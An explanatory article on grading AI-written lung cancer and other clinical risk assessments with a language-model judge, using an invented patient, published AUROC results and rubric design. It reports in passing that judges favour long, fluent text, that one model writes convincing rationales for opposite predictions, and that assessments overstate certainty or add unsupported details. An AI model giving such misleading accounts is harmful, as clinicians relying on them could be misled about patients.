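# Grading AI-generated clinical risk assessments with a language model as judge

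## What is graded, and against what

Clinical risk prediction means estimating how likely a patient is to have a particular event, such as a hospital readmission or a cancer diagnosis, within a stated period. Doctors have long used statistical formulas for this, and more recently developers have turned to large language models, AI systems that take in and generate text. These models can write a risk assessment from the record, which is the patient's electronic health record up to the moment of prediction. The assessment contains an estimate of the risk, a summary of the patient's history, and a rationale explaining the estimate. The outcome is what later happens to the patient.

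A hospital that runs such a system on all its patients will soon have more assessments than its clinicians can read. Some developers therefore use a second language model, called the judge, to check them. The judge grades the assessments against a rubric, a set of written criteria such as "every date matches the record" or "the summary leaves out no major risk factor".

### An assessment and the patient behind it

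*TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a patient's risk of one of 15 cancers a year ahead. The system splits the patient's record into chunks by date. Successive model calls process the chunks, updating a running summary and adding dated events to a separate memory so that early findings are not lost. A final call uses the summary and the memory to write the assessment, which has four parts: a narrative of the patient's history, a list of relevant events, a risk score from 1 to 10, and the reasoning behind the score.

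Mr Hale is an invented patient for such a system. On 4 March 2024, the date of prediction, he is 67 and still smokes, a pack a day for some 45 years. His record holds these entries:

- 2016: diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways
- June 2021: chest CT scan with emphysema and no nodule
- August 2023: weight 81 kg
- January 2024: antibiotics for a chest infection
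- 19 February 2024: chest CT scan with a 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe; weight 76 kg

The system returns this:

> Risk of a lung cancer diagnosis within one year: 7 out of 10 (estimated probability 20%).
>
> Summary: 67-year-old man, current smoker, COPD since 2016. CT in June 2021 showed emphysema and no nodule. CT on 19 February 2024 showed a 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Weight fell by 5 kg in six months.
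>
> Rationale: The nodule has appeared since 2021 in a heavy smoker with emphysema, and he is losing weight. The chest infection in January could explain the nodule, which lowers the estimate.
>
> Next step: referral to a respiratory clinic.

The percentage and the next step are additions to Zeng and colleagues' format, which scores risk from 1 to 10. That score ranks patients by risk but doesn't estimate how many of them will fall ill. A percentage such as 20% gives that estimate, so somebody can later check it.

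A conventional risk model would give only the number. One example is the PanCan (or Brock) model, a formula for lung nodules that Australia's screening programme uses. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol* (McCusker, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) lists its nine inputs: age, sex, family history, emphysema, the nodule's size, type, location and spiculation (a spiky edge), and the number of nodules. The model gives one probability of lung cancer, and the protocol ties an action to it. A patient below 1.5% has the next scan in two years, and a patient at 30% or more goes to a specialist. Almost the only thing to grade in such an output is whether the probabilities match actual outcomes.

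The formula would also be the wrong tool for Mr Hale. It has no input for change over time, such as growth, so the protocol reserves it for patients with no earlier scan to compare. It can't use the most worrying fact in his record, that the nodule was absent in 2021, or his weight loss. Other number-only models use far more of the record. The trained model that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison had 1,253 inputs, but it still returned no text for a clinician to check.

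Language-model systems differ in how easy they make that text to check. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes Cedar, a system built to predict complications and treatment goals in young people with diabetes. Cedar puts its evidence in a table of features, visits and values, each of which a clinician can look up. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that tags every claim in its rationale with the identifier of a passage in the record. Mr Hale's assessment has neither a table nor identifiers, so a judge or a clinician would have to find the 2021 scan unaided.

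### Where the judge came from

The practice began with chatbots. The research group LMSYS announced an open chatbot in *Vicuna* (March 2023) and reported that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Three months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues properly tested the method and named it "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with about 3,000 votes by experts and a similar number by members of the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

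Zheng and colleagues also described the formats that medical judges still use. In pairwise grading the judge picks the better of two answers, and in pointwise grading it scores one answer alone. Either format can include a reference answer, which helped a great deal on questions with a definite solution. On a small set of mathematics problems, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. Nobody can write a reference solution for Mr Hale, because many different assessments of him would be acceptable.

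One reason language-model judges spread to medicine is that older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference answer, and a good summary can share few of them. Judges also save money and time. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid $9.17 for each human evaluation of an answer to a Rwandan health worker's question, against about $0.12 for the most expensive of their five language-model judges. At those rates, 10,000 evaluations would cost roughly $92,000 with human evaluators and $1,200 with that judge. A risk assessment would probably cost more to check than a short answer, because the checker also has to read the patient's record.

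*Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judges in healthcare, cites a study of record summaries in which the judge took 22 seconds per summary and physicians took about ten minutes. It also cites a study in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about 100 hospital stays against the records, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement.

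Language model judges have often disagreed with clinicians when grading other kinds of clinical text. The best judge in Williams and colleagues' study matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) replaced expert panels with judges on German hospital documents, which changed the winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons. Both studies used clinicians' opinions as the standard, much as Zheng and colleagues had used chatbot users' preferences. Users' preferences are arguably all that matters for a chatbot, but a risk assessment also makes claims about a patient's past and future, which can be false even if readers like them.

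### The record, the clinicians and the outcome

An assessment of Mr Hale is therefore graded on whether it is true to the record, whether an expert clinician would approve it, and whether the risk estimates for him and other patients, taken together, match what happened.

Suppose a second version of his assessment states that the nodule "has been stable since 2021" and gives a risk of 2 out of 10 because a stable nodule is reassuring. The reasoning is sensible, so a clinician who sees only this text may well approve it. Anyone who opens the 2021 scan report will see that it contradicts the claim and fail the assessment. Mistakes like this do occur. Two annotators compared 113 events from Zeng and colleagues' system with the records and found 11 inaccurate. Five of those were errors of time, typically an event labelled as new that was already in the record.

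Accuracy against the record is the easiest standard to apply at scale, since a program can do part of the checking. Palacios and colleagues checked 70,246 values that Cedar cited and found 4 that did not match. They call this a check on transcription, not on clinical judgment, and it is a little loose even for that purpose, because a value passes if it is within 0.5 units or 5% of the true one, whichever is larger. An HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.9% in the record could be cited as 7.3% and still pass, although 7% is the study's threshold for good control. The record can also be wrong. If a clerk once mistakenly entered Mr Hale as a former smoker, an assessment that repeats the error passes.

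A third version contains no false statements. It mentions his age, his smoking, his COPD and the 9 mm nodule, but leaves out the clear scan of 2021 and the weight loss. A lung specialist would reject it because the two missing facts make the case urgent. Judging whether an assessment is complete, its reasoning sound and its next step sensible takes this kind of expert reading. But the six clinicians in Williams and colleagues' study agreed with one another less than the five judges did, so whether an assessment passes can depend on which clinician grades it.

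A single patient's outcome is close to useless for grading an assessment, even though outcome looks like the firmest of the three yardsticks. Suppose the original assessment, with its 20% estimate, goes through, and a year later Mr Hale has no cancer; the nodule was a scar from the infection. That doesn't make the assessment wrong, because if the estimate is sound, four in five patients like him will have no diagnosis. A diagnosis after a low estimate proves just as little. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, a study of 130 people who all went on to have lung cancer, found that the Brock model had put 51 of them below 10%. But the study included no one who stayed well, so it can't show what share of people with low estimates have cancer. Among many people at low risk, a few will have cancer even if every estimate is right. In the screening trial behind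 the Australian protocol, 8 of the 3,381 people in the lowest risk band had a lung cancer diagnosis within two years.

So we have to test estimates against the outcomes of many patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the probability that a random patient who had the outcome (a case) has a higher estimate than a random patient who did not (a control). Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every case above every control gives 1.

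The AUROC can be worked out by hand for five patients. Suppose Mr Hale, who has a score of 7, turns out to have cancer, which makes him a case. A second case has a score of 4, and three controls have scores of 5, 3 and 2. Pairing each case with each control gives six pairs. The case has the higher score in every pair except the one that matches the second case's 4 with the control's 5. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half a pair in the right order.

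For lung cancer, Zeng and colleagues' system reached an AUROC of 0.785 on 500 cases and 500 controls, and the best number-only model reached 0.796. They defined a case by two diagnosis codes within two months, which is an imperfect stand-in for a confirmed cancer. The AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though Mr Hale's 20% would become 0.2%. Calibration is a separate property that measures whether events happen as often as the stated risks imply.

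It also ignores the text entirely, and good text can accompany a poor estimate. In *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians rated rationales for 30 intensive-care patients. The general-purpose model GPT-5.1 got the highest marks, 4.68 out of 5 against 4.48 for the paper's own system, but it was clearly worse at identifying the patients who would die, scoring 49.3 against 59.0 on a measure related to the AUROC. With two raters and 30 patients, the lead in the ratings is fragile, but even a tie would not have revealed the gap in prediction. *TRIAGE* also shows two fluent rationales that one model wrote for the same patient. One assembles the evidence for death and predicts it, and the other does the same for survival.

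Palacios and colleagues graded one system, Cedar, against all three standards: the record, the outcome and clinicians' views. Cedar made almost no errors when checked against the record. Against the outcome, it reached an average AUROC of 0.815 in type 2 diabetes, higher than the trained models. For the clinicians' views, two specialists read Cedar's cited evidence and reasoning for 63 predictions, without seeing the probability or the outcome, and named the prediction that the rationale supported. They chose the same prediction as Cedar in 92% and 89% of cases. But the researchers had deliberately sampled both right and wrong predictions, and 31 of the 63 were wrong. At least one specialist chose the same wrong prediction in 29 of those 31 cases, and both did in 24. Across both specialists, they agreed with Cedar in 61 of 64 readings when it was right and in 53 of 62 when it was wrong.

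Their agreement carried little information about whether the prediction would come true. One reason is that most of Cedar's errors were changes in a patient's condition that had no warning signs in the record. The design may be another, since the specialists saw only the evidence that Cedar had selected. Palacios and colleagues conclude that Cedar's errors cannot be detected from its rationale, and they leave open whether clinicians with the full record would catch more of them. A judge given only the rationale is in the same position as those two specialists.

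## A judge for lung cancer risk assessments, step by step

Zeng and colleagues also built a judge, to test whether TrajOnco, their cancer risk system, writes better assessments than a single call to the underlying language model. They had GPT-5 compare the two sets of assessments on correctness, completeness, reasoning, use of time and actionability. They published the full prompt, so we can follow the grading from the patient's record to the final percentages and see what information the judge had at each step.

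### How TrajOnco writes an assessment

TrajOnco first turns the record into one text in date order, with the patient's demographics at the top and diagnoses, measurements, laboratory results, medications and procedures below. It cuts this text into chunks of at most 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and keeps every entry together with its date. A series of "worker agents" then reads the chunks from oldest to newest. Each worker is a call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with written instructions. It receives one chunk, the previous worker's summary and the last ten events in the memory. It returns an updated summary, a provisional risk of low, moderate or high, and any new events for the memory. The instructions deliberately set a low bar for keeping events, because when a worker reads the entries for 2016, it isn't yet clear which of them will matter in 2024.

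The final call, the "manager agent", receives the last summary and the whole memory, but not the record itself. If a worker had stored Mr Hale's clear 2021 scan as an event, the manager could compare it with the 2024 nodule even if later summaries had left the scan out. But TrajOnco might have missed both findings, because Zeng and colleagues used only coded data, without clinical notes or scan reports. The nodule would have reached the system only if somebody had entered it as a code.

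The design comes from *Traj-CoA* (2025), an earlier lung cancer system that did read notes and radiology reports. Its AUROC was 0.766 on 28 cases and 272 controls, and fell to 0.748 without its memory. That drop is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the full system, so it is weak evidence that the memory improves prediction.

Zeng and colleagues' lung cancer sample was much larger, with 500 cases and 500 controls matched by sex and age group. The records stopped a year before the diagnosis. TrajOnco reached an AUROC of 0.785. The single agent, one GPT-4.1-mini call that read the whole record and answered in the same format, reached 0.765. The number-only model, XGBoost, reached 0.796. XGBoost is a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Zeng and colleagues trained and tuned it on a separate set of about 337,000 patients, while TrajOnco had no training.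 I calculate roughly that each figure has a margin of error of almost 0.03, so the order of the three is uncertain.

TrajOnco performed better with a longer history. Its AUROC rose from 0.614 when it was given only the latest 2,000 tokens of each record, about half a year on average, to 0.789 with up to 256,000 tokens, or 5.7 years. But a higher AUROC doesn't show that the written assessments reflect good use of the longer history, so Zeng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to evaluate that.

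### The judge's instructions and its verdicts

For each patient, GPT-5 received TrajOnco's assessment and the single agent's, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, which makes it reason at length before answering. Their prompt told it to act as an expert lung specialist and an impartial judge. For each dimension, it named a winner or declared a tie, with a short justification. It also named an overall winner. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

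The table gives the five definitions in shortened form, with TrajOnco's results against the single agent. The remaining verdicts were ties.

| Dimension | What the judge had to assess | TrajOnco's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical correctness | Is the risk assessment plausible, and does it fit expert knowledge and the actual diagnosis? | More wins than losses |
| Completeness and detail | Does it use all the relevant data in the record, with no critical factor missing and nothing irrelevant? | 64% and 33% |
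| Clinical reasoning | How well does it build an argument from the factors it lists? | 54% and 43% |
| Temporal reasoning | How well does it interpret changes over time and connect them to the period of the prediction? | 68% and 23% |
| Clarity and actionability | Is it clear, and does it help clinicians to make decisions and communicate? | More wins than losses |

TrajOnco's lead is widest in temporal reasoning, which the chain of workers and the memory were meant to improve. Its lead in clinical reasoning is much narrower, at 11 points. If the judge compared all 500 cases, the margin of error on that gap is about 9 points, so TrajOnco is probably ahead but perhaps not by much.

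TrajOnco's advantage also grew with the length of the record, which its design would explain. A quarter of the lung cancer cases had records shorter than 8,700 tokens, which fit into one chunk. For those patients, one worker reads everything and the manager rewrites the result, which is close to what the single agent does. The longest quarter of records ran to 73,000 tokens or more and needed at least five workers. The single agent has to find the important entries in a record that long in one call, and language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Longer records may also have led TrajOnco to write longer assessments, which some judges prefer regardless of content.

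Zeng and colleagues used a judge a second time, to test a faster version of TrajOnco. In the original, each worker has to wait for the previous one, so long records take a long time. In the faster version, "preprocessor" calls first extract the informative events from all the chunks in parallel, and the usual chain then reads the shortened record. If the first stage shrinks a record of C chunks by a factor of q, the process takes roughly 1 + C/q steps instead of C. A record of eight chunks that shrinks to a quarter of its length takes three steps instead of eight, while a record of one chunk gains nothing. The average time fell by a third, from 48.5 to 32.3 seconds, although the paper reports a saving of 25%.

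The faster version had almost the same AUROC, 0.78 against 0.79, but the judge scored its text lower on reasoning, completeness and use of time. Zeng and colleagues suggest that each preprocessor left out details because it processed only one chunk, and their importance was clear only from the rest of the history. A judge is useful here because a developer looking only at AUROC would probably have adopted the faster version and missed the loss. A reader can tell from the two texts alone that one has fewer dates and findings, but it is harder to tell whether the missing ones mattered for the patient.

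### A verdict without the record

Apart from its instructions, the judge received the prediction question, the patient's actual diagnosis and the two assessments, but not the patient's record.

Suppose Mr Hale goes on to have lung cancer, and the judge compares two assessments of him. Assessment A describes the nodule as new since 2021 and gives a risk of 7. Assessment B describes it as stable since 2021 and gives a risk of 2. The judge will presumably prefer A, which is the right choice given Mr Hale's actual record. If the record instead showed the nodule at the same size on the 2021 scan, A would contain a serious error about time, and B would describe the nodule correctly. But the judge's input would be the same, so it would have no basis for changing its verdict, and it might well praise A for its temporal reasoning.

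The judge could not distinguish real trends from invented ones, so the 68% for temporal reasoning measures only how well TrajOnco's assessments appear to handle time. Given TrajOnco's design, the assessments are most likely full of dates and trends because it tracked the history well.

The problem is worse for completeness, because its definition refers directly to the data in the record. The judge's only substitute for the record was the competing assessment. If A mentions Mr Hale's weight loss and B doesn't, the judge can infer that B left it out, provided the weight loss is real. But it can't detect omissions that both assessments share, and there were probably some, because both came from GPT-4.1-mini.

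Repetition can also make an assessment look more detailed than it is. The *Traj-CoA* paper prints a complete assessment of an elderly woman with COPD who used to smoke, with a risk of 8 out of 10. The assessment lists eight cancer-related events, but only six are different facts, because her age and her COPD each appear twice even though the instructions ruled out duplicates. A judge would have to notice the repetition to avoid giving credit for it.

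The judge's prompt could have included the record. *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarising clinical documents, prints a judge prompt that places the source document above the summary and tells the judge to rely on that document alone. Lung cancer records are longer than most single documents, but the single agent in Zeng and colleagues' comparison read each record in one call, so a judge could have tried to do the same.

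The judge might still have missed omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) argues from tests on AI-written clinical notes that judges check what a note contains and tend to miss what it lacks. The researchers constructed the omissions in those tests, and the main results come from one family of judge models, so the size of the problem for risk assessments is unknown.

Another weakness is that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini both come from OpenAI. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a GPT judge may give high scores to text with errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. This shouldn't favour TrajOnco over the single agent, since the same model wrote both assessments, but the judge could have missed mistakes common to both.

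The missing record matters less for grading clinical reasoning and clarity, because a reader can often tell from the text whether a conclusion follows from the stated facts and whether the writing is clear. Actionability is harder to grade. The manager's instructions include no request for a recommendation, and the single agent answered in the same format. Unless the two systems gave advice unprompted, the judge had few proposed actions to grade, and its verdicts on actionability probably reflect mainly clarity.

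### Only patients with cancer

The judge compared assessments only for patients diagnosed with lung cancer. It was also given the diagnosis, which may have biased it toward whichever assessment gave the higher risk score. The comparison doesn't show how the two systems write about people who stay free of cancer.

In practice, those people would be nearly all of TrajOnco's patients. In *Zero-shot chain-of-agents framework predicts one-year lung cancer risk*, Alipour, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 500 cases and 125,000 controls, a ratio close to the real frequency of lung cancer in their database. TrajOnco's AUROC rose to 0.871, probably because the controls no longer matched the cases in age, which is a strong predictor. XGBoost reached 0.925. At the threshold the researchers chose, TrajOnco flagged 77.2% of the cases (about 386 people) and 17.5% of the controls (about 21,900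 people).

A clinician reviewing the flagged patients would therefore mostly read explanations of why somebody without lung cancer is at high risk. Some would be reasonable, as Mr Hale's would be if his nodule turned out to be a scar. Others might give too much weight to an old cough or a borderline blood test. The judge never compared two assessments of a patient without lung cancer, so it couldn't show whether TrajOnco exaggerates more or less than the single agent.

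The win rates would probably also be lower among controls, because TrajOnco's advantage was smaller on shorter records. In the matched sample, the median record was 11,500 tokens for controls and 26,400 for cases.

### The check by two people

The human evaluation was separate and only checked 113 events against the records. No clinician graded the assessments on the five dimensions. The two annotators, a doctoral student in biomedical informatics and a medical doctor, independently marked each event as correct or inaccurate and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their kappa was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found 102 events (90%) correct.

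Besides the five errors of time, TrajOnco made six errors of interpretation. In one, it referred to a "fasting glucose test" although the record didn't say whether the patient had fasted. In others, it overstated its certainty, for instance by calling a finding that could equally have been harmless "suggestive of disease progression." GPT-5 couldn't have caught mistakes like these without the record, and the word "fasting" may even have made the assessment look more precise.

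The sample of 113 events was small, so the true share of correct ones could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 95%, and the range is wider still because several events came from each patient. A clinician would also want to know how many *assessments* contain an error. The 11 errors could affect as many as 11 of the 30 patients, more than a third. The 30 patients came from the test sets for all 15 cancers, so probably only a few came from the lung cancer set the judge worked on.

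The annotators checked only the events that TrajOnco had listed, so an important event that it had missed couldn't count against it. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of summaries of mental health records, shows how much summaries can omit and still score well for faithfulness. Its judge put all 52 summaries in the top band for faithfulness and found only five distorted claims in total. But by a separate measure, about half of the medical concepts in the source were missing from the summaries. Many of these may have been unimportant, since a summary has to leave things out.

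Nobody checked the single agent's events either. TrajOnco's events may be more accurate, or TrajOnco may list more events and make more mistakes. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracies "did not materially compromise" the summaries' clinical validity or usefulness. That opinion is reasonable for errors as mild as the ones they describe, but they didn't test it by having clinicians use the assessments.

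The *Traj-CoA* researchers had taken a different approach. They used no judge, and instead read the charts of three patients with cancer to whom their system had given low scores:

- A woman in her early seventies had smoked heavily and had COPD. Recent scans showed a pneumonia clearing up, and the system put her cough and breathlessness down to her known illnesses. It gave her 3 out of 10.
- A patient in their fifties who had never smoked had a small nodule on a scan three years earlier. Later scans showed nothing new and suspicious, and the system gave a 4.
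- Another patient in her early seventies had asthma, a chronic cough and repeated exposure to fumes. The system noted the fumes, but gave more weight to clear scans and to the fact that she had never smoked. It gave her a 2.

The researchers concluded that the system relied too heavily on recent reassuring scans and might underestimate risk in people who have never smoked. The review covered only three charts, and the reviewers knew all three patients had cancer, which makes any warning sign look more obvious than it was. Still, the review identified two specific faults that a developer could try to fix, whereas a win rate of 54% doesn't identify any.

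### What the comparison can support

Zeng and colleagues tested whether their design improves the text compared with a single agent. The comparison suits that question well because both systems used the same model, records and output format, so the design is the main difference between them. The result shows only that when GPT-5 is told that a patient had lung cancer, it usually picks TrajOnco's assessment over the single agent's. That is a good enough reason to keep developing TrajOnco, or to choose its assessments for a proper trial with clinicians. It doesn't show whether any particular assessment is accurate or complete.

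Later reports on the same project claim more. Alipour and colleagues write that the judge "confirmed" that TrajOnco's reasoning was more complete and more "clinically grounded", but a judge without the record can't confirm that reasoning is grounded in it. The conference abstract by Zeng, Kim and colleagues, *Zero-Shot Lung Cancer Risk Prediction from Longitudinal Electronic Health Records*, credits the finding to "further evaluation" and doesn't mention a language model, so a reader could easily assume that doctors had read the assessments. In *Multi-agent LLM framework predicts one-year risk across multiple cancers* (2026), Zeng, Kim and colleagues again report stronger reasoning without naming the judge, though they call for more validation before clinical use and better calibration of the risk scores.

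*Traj-Evolve* (Zeng, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to *Traj-CoA* that learns from patients whose outcomes are already known. It generates several assessments of each patient and trains on those whose score fits the outcome, meaning 6 or more for a case and 4 or less for a control. It also looks up similar past patients before it scores a new one. On a test set of 1,000 patients, its AUROC was 0.860, against 0.814 for *Traj-CoA*. A judge with a similar pairwise protocol preferred the new system's output in 69% of overall verdicts.

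If that judge also knew the diagnosis, a system that predicts better would win more often even if its reasoning were no better, so the 69% would partly measure what the AUROC already measured. The researchers acknowledge that an assessment can reach the correct prediction through faulty reasoning. Their training method would keep such an assessment as a good example, because it selects by the score alone.

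## Writing the rubric: five dimensions made scorable

Zeng and colleagues' prompt for comparing TrajOnco's assessments with the single agent's gave GPT-5 a sentence or two on each dimension, and these explanations overlapped. The explanation of completeness included "the comprehensiveness of its reasoning", which a judge could equally credit under clinical reasoning. A developer who gets a low completeness score from such a prompt can't tell what was missing. Yes-or-no criteria solve much of this problem, provided that each one tests a single thing and the grader has the evidence to answer it.

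### Correctness

An assessment can misstate the record, make a false medical claim, or give a risk that doesn't fit the evidence. A single correctness score combines these faults, although each can occur without the others. Calling Mr Hale a former smoker misstates his record. Stating that emphysema has no bearing on lung cancer is wrong for any patient. An assessment could also get every fact and medical claim right and still rate his risk too low, at 1 out of 10.

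To check the facts, the grader needs the record. To check the medical claims, the grader needs a named guideline, because guidelines differ and change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, told their judge which edition of the tumour staging rules to apply. The risk level is harder, since the outcome of one patient is a poor guide to it. One solution is to have two specialists read the record, without the assessment, and write down the range of probabilities they would accept. The criteria are then:

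- Does each finding, value and date match the record?
- Does each general medical claim agree with the chosen guideline?
- Is the stated risk within the specialists' range?

A typical failure is an assessment with accurate facts and the wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues graded 30 language models on decisions about real patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. When choosing investigations for a new patient, HealthGPT-Pro-4B and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same for using the relevant findings in the record (93.1 and 94.3 out of 100), but 37.3 and 96.7 for the decisions themselves. The study graded clinical decisions rather than risk estimates, but a combined score would hide this kind of gap in either.

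### Completeness

A complete assessment contains every fact that would change the estimate or the next step, but it can omit many other relevant facts. Mr Hale's assessment can leave out the name of his antibiotic, but it must include the 2021 scan, even though the scan showed no nodule.

Judges tend to miss omissions, so the grader needs a list of these facts, and somebody has to write it from the record before reading the assessment.

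- Does the assessment mention each fact on the list?
- Does it include the findings that lower the risk as well as those that raise it?
- Does it give each fact only once?

The typical failure is a summary that reads smoothly but leaves out one important fact. Zhang and colleagues had their judge mark missing content and wrong content separately, and 29 of the 30 models left out more than they got wrong. The balance between the two depended heavily on the task. When choosing investigations, the models missed 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong, but when staging the tumour, they missed 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong. A developer would probably fix the omissions with better instructions about what to cover, but those instructions would do little for the staging errors.

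### Reasoning

Reasoning is the step from the facts to the estimate. The grader can judge most of it from the text alone, taking the stated facts as true.

- Does the rationale connect at least two specific findings to the level of risk?
- Does it consider another explanation, with evidence for or against it?
- Are its statements compatible with one another?

An assessment fails if it lists five risk factors and then gives a number without indicating which factors mattered. A rationale built on a false fact can pass all three criteria, because the assessment already loses a mark for the false fact elsewhere. Scoring the two separately lets the developer see that the fault lies in reading the record.

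### Use of time

This dimension covers comparisons between dated entries and their relevance to the prediction period. The grader scores "stable since 2021" here and "a 9 mm nodule in February 2024" under correctness. Without a division like this, an assessment would lose marks twice for one mistake. The grader needs the dated entries and the date of prediction.

- Do two dated entries support each use of a word such as "new", "stable" or "worsening"?
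- Does the assessment treat the latest result as the current one?
- Does the estimate apply to the coming year, and not to the patient's lifetime?

The typical failure is labelling an old event as new, as TrajOnco did. It is harder to notice when a reassuring result is out of date. One of Zhang and colleagues' patients had a recent scan of the nose and neck that showed no definite tumour, but the only recent check for spread elsewhere was an abdominal ultrasound. To meet the criterion, a response had to recognise that there was no definite sign of cancer, but that the gap in testing meant cancer could not be ruled out.

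### Actionability

An actionable assessment gives the clinician a next step, the reason for it and a time limit. "Refer to the respiratory clinic within two weeks because of a new 9 mm nodule" includes all three. "Consider CT, PET-CT, bronchoscopy and tumour markers" leaves the clinician to decide which test comes first and what its result would change. A test can be the right next step if it informs a decision, as the two-year follow-up scan does in the Australian protocol.

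The grader needs the record, to see which tests the patient has already had, and the local rules for referral.

- Does the assessment name a specific next step and the finding that justifies it?
- Does it give a time limit?
- Does it avoid repeating recent tests without a reason?

Adding criteria like these to the instructions of the system that writes the assessments could make its output less faithful to the record. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar when they replaced a short question with a checklist of what the answer should cover. Average decision scores rose for 28 of the 30 models, usually by a couple of points, but faithfulness to the record also fell for 28. One response to the checklist recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the patient was still having it.

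### When one quality raises every score

A long, fluent assessment can score higher on all five dimensions at once. It has room for more facts and dates, and its confident tone can pass for sound reasoning. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences scores that should be separate.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments of chatbot answers. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables behind many correlated scores. The scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same variable, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 (a loading of 1 would mean that the score measured nothing else). Correctness also had a moderate loading on a second variable, so the judge did distinguish it from style to some extent.

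High correlations between scores are the simplest warning sign that dimensions overlap. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the correlations among five criteria for business reports ranged from 0.45 (accurate data and presentation) to 0.74 (accurate data and correct execution). Five scores that overlap this much contain less information than five independent ones.

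But a high correlation doesn't prove that the judge is at fault, because a good system may really be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) addresses this problem in a study of 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on one criterion tends to do the same on the others, the residuals correlate, which suggests a halo effect. The language models showed this effect, but a comparison on the same scoring instruments found no good evidence that it was worse in them than in trained human raters.

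A developer could have the judge and several clinicians grade the same 100 risk assessments, then compare the ten correlations among the five dimensions between the two sets of scores. If completeness and reasoning correlate at 0.8 in the judge's scores but at 0.5 in the clinicians', the judge is probably blending the two dimensions, although random error in the clinicians' scores would also lower their correlation.

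The developer can also estimate how much of a correlation goes with length. If x and y are two scores and z is the word count, the correlation that remains after allowing for length is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Suppose completeness and reasoning scores correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with length at 0.6. Their partial correlation, controlling for length, is (0.7 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.53, so some of the overlap is associated with length but most of it isn't. The formula can overcorrect, since a longer assessment may really be more complete. A more direct test is to add three fluent sentences with no new information to an assessment and grade it again, which should not raise any score.

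Adding dimensions may make the problem worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that each extra dimension creates new ways for the scores to interfere with one another. Grading each dimension in a separate call to the judge is a partial remedy, and it halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) goes further and has its judges grade one criterion at a time.

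### General scales and the IDEA tool

The quickest rubric to write is a general scale that applies to every patient, such as "completeness, from 1 to 5". It takes minutes, but it doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, so scores that look comparable across patients may not be. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of emergency department notes in which raters using the PDQI-9, a general scale for clinical documents, had almost no agreement. Language-model judges also differ in how strictly they read a scale. Sunkavalli's judges had similar correlations with human scores, but the average scores of the most lenient and the strictest differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

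Established clinical instruments give the points a more definite meaning. The IDEA tool, which medical educators developed to assess students' admission notes, is the closest to what a risk assessment needs. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, revised it and spelled out how a note earns each of its ten points:

- **Interpretive summary (0 to 4):** one point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the course over time and precise clinical terms.
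- **Differential diagnosis (0 to 2):** two points for naming the possible diagnoses and explicitly ranking them, one if either is only implied.
- **Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0 to 2):** one point for one objective finding in its support, two for more.
- **Alternative diagnoses explained (0 to 2):** the same scale, applied to at least one alternative.

Three physicians who scored 50 notes with the revised tool reached an ICC of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The original tool's ICC was 0.55, but from only 15 notes and with a margin of error so wide that the size of the improvement is uncertain. The three raters had also helped write the revised tool. Notes averaged 3.4 out of 4 on the summary but only 0.5 out of 2 on alternative diagnoses.

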